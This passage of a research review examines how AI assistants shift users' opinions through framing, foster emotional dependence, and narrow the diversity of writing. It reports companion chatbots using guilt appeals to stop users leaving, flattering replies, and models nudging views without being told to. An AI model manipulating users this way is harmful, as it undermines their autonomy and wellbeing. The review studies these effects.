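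A conversation can also produce a lasting change for the better. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, randomly assigned 400 people to an unrelated conversation or to one in which an AI questioned them about the limits of their knowledge. The second group's self-rated intellectual humility (readiness to accept that they might be wrong) rose 0.19 points more than the first group's on a seven-point scale. The difference was still 0.19 points two weeks later, though the estimate is uncertain enough that up to half of the effect could have faded. The second group's conversation also taught them what a humble person is like, which may have changed how they described themselves more than how they think.

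| Study | What the conversation changed | Time to follow-up | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahjabin and Baten | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgments of immoral acts (argument for leniency) | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Inclination toward moral rules or consequences | 2 weeks | 59% and 74% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
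| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The shares fall as the delay grows, but the studies used different models, people and questions, so the shares cannot be read as a single effect fading over time. The two moral studies were also small, and because they asked about the same cases each time, some participants may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them to be consistent.

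Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave some patients a health chatbot for a single visit to the doctor and followed them for three to six months. These patients later used outpatient care about as often as others, but there was a lasting effect on the diagnostic tests they received. The chatbot may have changed what patients wanted from their doctors. The patients may also have kept consulting other AI tools on their own, in which case the lasting effect would come from repeated use.

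### Influence without an instruction to persuade

An early experiment showed that AI writing assistants can shift people's opinions as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that tended to suggest text favoring one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned toward that side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports the same kind of shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people.

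These users had not asked for anyone's opinion, but the researchers had built the bias into the tool. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model also shifts opinion without deliberate bias. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read GPT-4o's, which were factually accurate. Those who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave slightly more liberal answers on related issues than those who read Wikipedia's, by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. GPT-4o summaries with a deliberate liberal slant moved opinion by 0.21 points, only about twice as much.

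Wikipedia is a useful comparison because many people would otherwise have read it, but the comparison does not establish which text was more balanced. The effect works through framing, meaning which facts a text puts first and how it describes them, so a grader who checked every sentence for accuracy would find nothing wrong. Deliberately partisan chatbots also often rely on framing, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025).

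Conversation can have a similar effect. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. A control group recorded their views without talking to an AI. All 616 participants, including the control group, rated their opinion from 0 to 10 before and after. The model moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough" even when it had no assigned position. When the researchers told it to hold that position, without telling it to persuade, the shift was 0.96 points. When they told it to hold the opposite position, it moved people only 0.38 points the other way.

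The unprompted shift was thus more than a third as large as the shift toward the same side in conversations with an assigned position. It was larger among people who had disagreed with the model's default leaning, so the model was not simply reinforcing what users already thought. Flattery had no detectable association with changes of opinion, which suggests that a test for flattery would miss this kind of influence. However, 98% of the conversations without an assigned position contained flattery, so there were few without it for comparison. The experiment also covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

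Shu et al. and Frantzi et al. measured opinion immediately after a single exposure. The long follow-ups come from experiments in which the AI was instructed to persuade people, and a shift caused by framing may not fade at the same rate. It might fade faster because people were barely thinking about the issue, or more slowly because they never noticed an argument they could later reject.

### When a shift is an improvement

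Conversations with AI can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, and this benefit does not seem to depend on special trust in machines. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations work even when people think the AI is a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports a similar result for false beliefs about health. But AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in reviewing other work.

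Improvement is harder to define on political questions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a standard taken from deliberative polls, in which members of the public study and discuss an issue before giving their opinion. Across 4,088 conversations with six models on 65 policy questions, the average changes in opinion correlated with those in earlier deliberative polls. The models' influence therefore partly resembled that of informed discussion. However, a correlation across questions does not rule out bias on individual ones, and deliberative polls reflect only one view of how people should form opinions.

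### Repeated conversations

The follow-up data allow a rough calculation of how small shifts might build up. Suppose that an effect fades at a constant rate, so that a share r of it survives each month. If 12.9 points become 1.9 after ten months, then r = (1.9/12.9)^(1/10), or about 0.83. Suppose also that an assistant nudges a user's opinion by 0.5 points in the same direction once a month. After n months the total shift is

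0.5 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = 0.5 × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

The total reaches about 2.6 points after a year and levels off near 0.5/(1 − r), or 2.9 points, where the amount that fades each month equals the amount the new nudge adds. The confidence interval for the ten-month effect puts this ceiling between about 1.7 and 3.9 points.

At the constant rate, 83% of an effect would remain after a month, but in 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% did. Unless differences in the models and issues explain the gap, most of the effect probably fades within weeks and the rest much more slowly. If 39% remains after the first month and that remainder then shrinks by about 10% a month, the curve fits both follow-ups and the ceiling becomes 2.4 points.

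A permanent effect would make a larger difference. If a tenth of every nudge never faded, that part alone would grow by 0.05 points a month and reach 6 points after ten years. A follow-up at ten months cannot distinguish a permanent effect from one that is still slowly fading.

The sum also assumes that each nudge works as well as the previous one, which may be wrong. People may learn little from the tenth version of an argument, and someone already near the end of the scale has less room to move. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, suggests that making people less certain is easier than entrenching their views. On the other hand, reminders may stop an earlier shift from fading. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became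 more biased themselves.

The assistant's own leaning also changes over time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites weekly measurements over nine months (36 weeks) in which the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. An assistant that someone used for several years might nudge them in different directions, and the effects would partly cancel.

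*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few datasets on repeated conversations about the same subject. In it, 770 Italian adults each discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks, and reported after each conversation how far it had changed their opinion. Researchers can use the data to study how these reports develop over a month, but not to estimate how much the AI changed opinion overall, because every participant discussed their topic with an AI. The 770 are also a minority of the 2,644 people who registered, and people who stay for four debates may be unusually open to such debates.

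A randomised trial could test accumulation directly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a suitable design for a different question. It assigned 1,400 Americans either to 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. A similar trial with an ordinary assistant and questions about policy would need many more people. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a shift of 0.5 points (0.02 standard deviations) would take about 40,000 people per group. Measuring opinions beforehand could reduce this to about 4,700 if they were as stable as in Frantzi and colleagues' control group, where the correlation between the two ratings was 0.94. Opinions would probably be less stable over several months.

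### Effects outside experiments

The effects are likely to be smaller in ordinary life than in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who spent 15 minutes reading arguments about one policy. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention. People also hear from rival campaigns, friends and the news, and they hold firmer views on familiar subjects. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which likely Trump voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris. They moved 3.9 points toward Harris, compared with the 13 points for UK policies.

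A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of models and instructions and found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour such as signing a petition. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but in one of the experiments it was the least effective way to change behaviour.

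These are strong arguments against expecting one persuasive conversation to swing an election. They apply less well to default assistants, which reach people who came for help rather than to be persuaded. These users are already attentive, and they may return every day. Rival campaigns push in opposite directions, but a model's default leaning pushes all its users the same way, which could also make their opinions more alike. However, most requests have nothing to do with politics, and the measured tilts are small. The net effect also depends on what people would have read instead, which may also have been slanted.

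Warnings are a promising defence against chatbots instructed to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades less when people see it as politically biased.

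With an ordinary assistant there is no persuasive intent to disclose. Its developer could warn users about its leanings, but would first have to measure them on each topic, and again for each new version. Even then, a warning may not be enough. Teng and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes even when users knew about the bias in advance.

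## Emotional dependence that grows with repeated use

Emotional dependence may grow as someone returns to the same assistant day after day, whereas most of the persuasive effect of a single conversation fades within weeks. Many people already use AI in ways that could lead to dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults representative of the UK population in age, gender and race. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users had turned to a general assistant such as ChatGPT rather than a product designed for companionship.

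### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge after many repetitions, as when someone opens a phone game every evening long after it stopped being fun. With an assistant, liking is how pleasant or engaging a user finds a conversation. Signs of wanting are that the user seeks the next conversation and feels distress when the conversations end.

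A rating given right after a conversation measures only liking. To measure wanting, researchers have to wait until a person has used the assistant repeatedly and then ask how they feel about being without it. This limitation also affects training, because developers train models partly on people's preferences in short exchanges, and the PRISM-X experiment found that those preferences favor relationship-seeking behavior.

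A fall in liking is not necessarily a problem. The excitement of a new friendship also wears off, while the attachment deepens and the friend becomes a source of support. The pattern to worry about is a user wanting the relationship more while getting less from it.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, offers an explanation of why people come to want a companion chatbot, a program built for a lasting personal relationship. People under stress seek out someone who reliably comforts them, try to stay close, and suffer when that person disappears. A companion is always available and seldom judgmental. Some companions also appeal to the user's wish to look after others. All five companion platforms in an audit used emotional manipulation, such as guilt appeals, when users tried to leave, and these tactics made people stay longer.

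A grader could spot a guilt appeal before release but could not tell how strongly it would affect someone who had talked to the same character for six months. De Freitas predicts that stronger attachment makes such tactics more effective, but this has not yet been confirmed.

### A trial that varied the model's warmth

Kirk and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, set out to measure liking and wanting separately. They first needed a way to make a model warmer or colder by known amounts. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, v, which researchers add at one layer:

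a′ = a + λv

Here a is the model's original list and λ sets the dose. The researchers trained v on pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one impersonal. Adding v makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes impersonal ones more likely. They used five doses with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, from −1, which made it cold and formal, to +1, which made it use humour, simulate emotion, claim lived experience and show personal interest. At 0 the model behaved as usual.

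A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. However, the vector changed flattery as well as warmth. The model's score on flattery tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so the trial measures their combined effect.

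The main trial ran between April and June 2025. Each of the 2,028 participants was to talk to a model at one randomly assigned dose for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a separate arm, 1,506 people had a single session and answered further questions about a month later. Dropout was low. In the four-week arm, 1,996 people had at least one conversation, and 1,820 of them reached the final session.

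The table compares the two warmer doses with the two colder ones. All measures use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of warm over cold models, in points | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the model was | 0.2 (no detectable difference) | Little change |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 | Fell at all doses, faster with warmer models |
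| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose at all doses, faster with warmer models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Measured only before and after |

The warm models' lead in engagement shrank by 62%. About half of this came from people tiring of the warm models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session. The rest came from people growing to like the cold models more, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session.

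Every Friday, participants rated the statement that they felt sad their conversations were finished for the week. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, but most of the rise came in the final week. On that last Friday, they were about to lose daily access altogether. The trial is therefore better evidence of distress at losing an assistant than of sadness that builds steadily.

The topic of conversation had a clearer effect over time. People who discussed their emotional lives relied on the AI more than those who discussed policy, by 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. Relying on the AI meant acting on its advice or wishing they could consult it between sessions.

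Participants' behavior could also show attachment. At the end, they could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% said goodbye. Those who did were much sadder that the conversations were over (66 points versus 36). But on average, warm models did not receive more goodbyes than cold ones, because the coldest model also received many.

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of about 0.5, and people found the warmest model less appealing. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median model from 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. Scores had been rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, so ordinary assistants were moving toward the dose that produced the most attachment.

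Despite the extra attachment, the trial found no measurable average benefit or harm to health from warmth. On a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing, users of warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). On a score for loneliness and social connection, they differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

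A single session with a warm model had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later, whereas four weeks of conversations raised it by 5.8 points. This suggests that repetition matters but does not prove it, because participants were randomly assigned to warmer or colder models, but not to the single-session or four-week group. People who sign up for 20 conversations may differ from those who sign up for one, for instance in how much they already enjoy talking to AI. Therefore, only the comparisons between warm and cold models within each group are causal.

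### Number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking for the AI and sadness that the conversations were over rose or fell during the month. Both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. In 13.8%, liking rose while sadness fell. In the remaining 23.0%, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers interpret as a sign of dependency forming.

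They expressed the effect of warm models on this profile as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who have to encounter a risk factor for one additional person to develop the outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share with the outcome among those exposed − share in the comparison group)

For warm models compared with cold ones, the number was 23. The share of users with the profile was therefore 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points, higher with warm models, which is about 43,000 additional people per million users. For warm models on emotional topics compared with cold models on policy debates, the number was 11, or about 91,000 additional people per million.

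These figures are uncertain. The researchers tested only for an increase, and when their results are converted to ordinary 95% confidence intervals, they range from about zero to 87,000 per million for the first comparison and from 29,000 to 153,000 for the second. The comparison is also with a colder AI, so the figures don't measure how many people would fit the profile because they used AI at all.

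The profile is also not a diagnosis. It includes anyone whose liking fell and whose sadness rose, however slightly. Nobody assessed whether participants had lost control of their use or were neglecting other parts of their lives. Going by the published figures, about a fifth of the people who used cold models also fitted the profile. Many of the people who fitted it may simply have found the sessions a little duller by the end and still been sorry to see them stop. Kirk and colleagues think their results fit addiction less well than displacement, in which AI takes time from healthier activities.

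### Assigned use and chosen use

In a second four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to nine versions of a chatbot, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But choosing to use the chatbot more was associated with consistently worse outcomes, whatever the condition.

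The two results are different kinds of evidence because participants were randomly assigned to conditions but chose how much to use the chatbot beyond what the study required. Loneliness may therefore have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. Fang has warned against concluding that heavier use necessarily does harm, and points out in *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, an article carried by MIT Media Lab, that the study did not control for the amount of use as a main factor and had no comparison group without a chatbot.

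Fang and colleagues found no effect of condition, but this does not contradict the steering experiment, because they varied voice and topic, while Kirk and colleagues varied warmth itself and included deliberately cold models. Fang and colleagues also had smaller groups. With about 327 people in each mode, they could reliably detect differences between two modes as small as 0.22 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues could detect differences as small as 0.14 because they compared about 800 people who used warm models with 800 who used cold ones.

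To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers have to randomise the amount of use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for two weeks and 319 to give it up for one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, and social interaction increased.

This is better evidence than the association with heavy use, but it concerns AI use in general. Participants used AI for work and entertainment as well as company, so the benefit may have come from whatever they did instead. They also knew they had given it up and may have expected to feel better. Even so, the result would be surprising if most users were already emotionally dependent, because two weeks without AI should have made them lonelier.

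### A year of companion use

Effects that take longer than a month would not appear in these trials. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months.

Three-quarters of those who returned still used the service. A year later, people who had used it more intensively at the start used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had done both before. This fits a relationship that deepens with use, although a lasting trait such as shyness could also explain it.

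The associations with wellbeing were very small. Engagement at the start had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and later engagement. They also found indirect associations, which they calculated by multiplying the associations along a chain. At follow-up, people whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and people who spent one standard deviation more time with others had wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about −0.02 standard deviations. A second chain, from early engagement through later engagement to wellbeing, gave −0.02 to −0.03.

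Nobody would notice a difference that small in one person, and companions may not have caused it. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with wellbeing, so they could not tell which came first. Someone who is unhappy may see friends less and talk to a chatbot more.

The study is also limited because 63% of participants did not return. Many had left the platform through which the researchers recruited them. Heavier users were less likely to return, so the study lost many of the people most likely to be dependent. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for dropout, but the correction cannot fully account for differences they did not measure.

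A smaller study suggests that what people use AI for may matter more than how often they use it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports on 114 people contacted a year after a five-week experiment. Some of them had talked to an AI every day about personal struggles and similar subjects, which increased their attachment but not their self-reported dependence. A year later, the researchers found no detectable difference between these people and the rest, but with groups of 69 and 45, they could reliably have detected only a difference of more than half a standard deviation.

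Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties correlated more strongly with problematic use (0.69) than frequency of use did (0.44). Some of the stronger correlation may reflect overlapping questions, because the problematic-use scale also covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness.

### Relief from loneliness

People return to AI companions partly because talking to them helps. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as one with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up.

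The steering experiment found a similar pattern in mood. Warm models improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the benefit shrank over the month, and people's health did not measurably improve. Relief that wears off gives people a reason to come back, which may explain why they keep wanting to use the models even as they like them less.

Whether a companion helps also depends on what it replaces. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion had better wellbeing and felt more connected to their university than students without one. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face. For someone with nobody to text, the relevant comparison is between having a companion and not having one.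 The benefit can also be far greater for some users than an average suggests. In one study, 3% of users of the companion app Replika said it had helped prevent them from taking their own lives.

### When the companion changes or disappears

Dependence becomes most visible when a company changes the product. In 2023 Replika's owner removed erotic roleplay without warning. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), about half of the app's users had designated their companion as a romantic partner. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses the removal as a natural experiment, comparing users before and after it. The share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65%.

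This was a fivefold increase, and its suddenness makes other causes less likely. But 0.65% is a share of posts, not users, and a few distressed people can write many posts. People with the strongest feelings are also the most likely to post.

People's reactions seem to depend on their relationship with the product. De Freitas describes a comparison between Replika's change and OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and a stronger sense of loss. In surveys, regular Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. In both communities, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure.

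A complete shutdown can have similar effects. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when the companion app Soulmate closed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how such relationships should end.

Behavioural tests of a new model before deployment would not reveal the harm to users from losing the old one. Even an improvement could cause this harm. A model that flatters less and keeps more distance would score better on the proxies for dependence, but replacing a warmer model with it overnight could distress people who already depended on the warmer one.

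### What dependence scales measure

Estimates of how common dependence is vary widely, largely because researchers count different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | People who liked the AI less over four weeks but were sadder when conversations ended | 23% of participants |
| Milton and colleagues | People who agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots | 26% of participants |
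| Suh and colleagues | People with an average score above the midpoint of a scale of problematic use | 6% of participants |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Conversations with at least one sign of emotional overreliance | 63% of conversations |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Conversations with observable harm | 11% of conversations |

Many of the scales are based on measures of problematic internet use and gaming, which are themselves based on criteria for diagnosing addiction. They measure preoccupation, distress when the product is unavailable, loss of control and neglect of other activities. Suh and colleagues note that critics object to treating heavy use of ChatGPT as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and harm to everyday life. For example, a translator who uses an assistant all day may still be able to stop.

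The scales can also miss people who consider themselves dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who called themselves dependent still disagreed, on average, with the statements on existing dependence scales. They described using chatbots constantly and for everything, and handing over their schoolwork and decisions. Only five mentioned companionship. Their dependence was mostly practical, so questions about emotional need would detect it poorly.

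The low figure from Suh and colleagues has the opposite limitation. They left out the scale's questions about anxiety when the AI is unavailable and about failed attempts to cut down, because another scale in their survey included similar questions. Those two questions come closest to measuring whether people want an AI's company and are distressed at losing it, so a low score on the rest does not rule out emotional dependence.

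Nguyen and colleagues separate how people rely on a companion chatbot from how that reliance affects them. They examined 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Signs of overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, were much more common than observable harm and did not necessarily lead to it. However, a transcript contains only what the user chose to mention, so it may not show, for example, that someone has stopped seeing friends.

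### Vulnerable users

The evidence is weakest for the people who may be at greatest risk. Kirk and colleagues recruited adults from the general population and monitored their welfare throughout, as research ethics required. Even in this group, the average result could hide serious harm to a minority. The confidence interval for emotional health extends to −0.05 standard deviations. That average would result if 40 of the roughly 800 people who used warm models got worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed.

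Vulnerable people are also more likely to drop out of long studies. In the research by Suh and colleagues, 74% of those who did not return for the follow-up had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned.

De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 US teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion, 13% used one daily, and about a third had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation. De Freitas suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their social sensitivity develops before their impulse control, and that older people who have lost family or pets may be too. Neither suggestion has much direct evidence. In the study by Suh and colleagues, older participants reported more problematic use than younger ones, but only three of the 114 participants were under 26.

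People's attitudes to the chatbot may be a better guide to emotional dependence than their age. Fang and colleagues found more dependence among participants who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it. These findings are also associations, and dependence may cause such feelings as much as result from them.

The most serious reports come from individual cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a US lawsuit that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. One case cannot establish how often AI companions contribute to such deaths, and a trial of 2,000 monitored adults is far too small to find out. Researchers would need records from whole services, such as the ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI has analysed,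 and information about what happened to users afterwards.

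## Loss of diversity in writing and opinion across users

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of what people write, think or choose. Unlike emotional dependence, it is a property of a group, and it can occur even while every individual text improves. A developer who grades texts one by one can therefore miss it.

### How every text can improve while variety falls

Suppose four people each write a short story for a village magazine, and a judge scores each story out of ten. The four then write again with help from the same assistant, which suggests to each of them a plot about a hidden door.

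| Writer | Plot without help | Score | Plot with help | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A lighthouse closes | 4 | A child finds a hidden door | 6 |
| Ben | Two brothers quarrel over a boat | 5 | A child finds a hidden door | 7 |
| Chloe | A baker cheats in a contest | 5 | A child finds a hidden door | 6 |
| Dev | A dog runs for mayor | 7 | A dog runs for mayor | 8 |

With the assistant's help, every score rises and the average goes from 5.25 to 6.75, so the judge would recommend the assistant. But the plots of the four stories differ in all six pairs without help and in only three with it, so the magazine's readers would get the same story three times.

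Doshi and Hauser (2024) found this pattern in an experiment with GPT-4, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some had no help, some could request one story idea from the model, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

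Raters judged the stories 5.4% more novel when writers could get one idea from an AI and 8.1% more novel when they could get five. Less creative writers gained most, and the most creative gained little. But the stories also became more alike. Their similarity to the average of the other stories in their group rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and by 0.72 points with five. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

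Novelty scores went up even as the stories became more alike, because raters judged each story on its own. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

### Two measures of diversity

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between all possible pairs of texts. For n texts, with d(i, j) the distance between texts i and j, it is

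D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs with i < j.

In the magazine example, d is 1 if two plots differ and 0 if they match, so D falls from 1 to 0.5. For real texts, researchers usually turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. They often measure the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

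Effective rank measures how many independent ways the texts differ from one another. Researchers find the directions along which the embeddings vary and calculate the share pₖ of the total variation that lies along each one. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

If stories vary equally in four respects, each respect accounts for 25% of the variation and the effective rank is 4. If one respect accounts for 85% of the variation and the other three for 5% each, the effective rank falls to about 1.8.

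Mean pairwise distance and effective rank can disagree. If essays for and against a tax differ only in which side they take, their mean pairwise distance could still be high while their effective rank is close to 1. Both measures also depend on what the embedding captures, and an embedding that mainly reflects vocabulary can miss a change in ideas.

### Repetition within and between models

AI can narrow the writing of a whole society only if a model gives similar answers to different people, competing models give similar answers too, and users keep what the models give them. If competing models differed, people could restore variety by choosing different products. If the resulting text enters the training data, the next model may learn from writing that is already less varied.

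There is good evidence that models repeat themselves, though the extent is disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that had many possible good answers, such as writing a slogan. They gave 25 models 100 of these requests, 50 times each. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to describe a phone case.

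One likely cause of the loss of diversity is that language models learn to predict probable text, which favours common expressions over rare ones. Later training may add to the loss. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models, which score answers during training, matched people's ratings less reliably when the answers were about equally good. A reward model that wrongly prefers one of several good answers could teach a language model to stop giving the others.

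High similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a setting meant to increase variety. Models therefore do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style.

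The re-analysis also corrected the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two visible groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 90% of answers from 43 of the models and weavers in 3%, along with many rare alternatives. The answers still concentrate strongly on one idea, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same request, there is no way to tell whether the models' metaphors are less varied than people's.

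For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 195 debates from the *New York Times*, in which invited writers answered a question in short essays, and put the same questions to five models from different companies. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility, which only two of the nine human writers argued.

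The gap might be smaller with ordinary people, because editors have good reason to choose writers for a debate who will disagree with each other. But the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it. Most of the models' individual arguments were ordinary, since 77% matched one that a human writer had made in the same debate.

### What users keep

People who get similar suggestions from AI may still produce different work, because they can reject or rewrite the suggestions. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most earlier studies compared text written only by AI with text written only by people, which leaves out people who write with AI's help.

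In the story experiment, writers who could request an idea from the AI wrote stories that were about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than unaided writers' stories were. Padmakumar and He found in another experiment that writing argumentative essays with a model trained to follow instructions made different authors' essays more alike (described in Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*).

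People may also pick up a model's vocabulary even when they aren't using the model to write. Kosch and colleagues cite a study of podcasts which found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in spontaneous academic speech after its release. The study used other data to estimate how common those words would have become without ChatGPT, which makes it stronger evidence than the rise alone.

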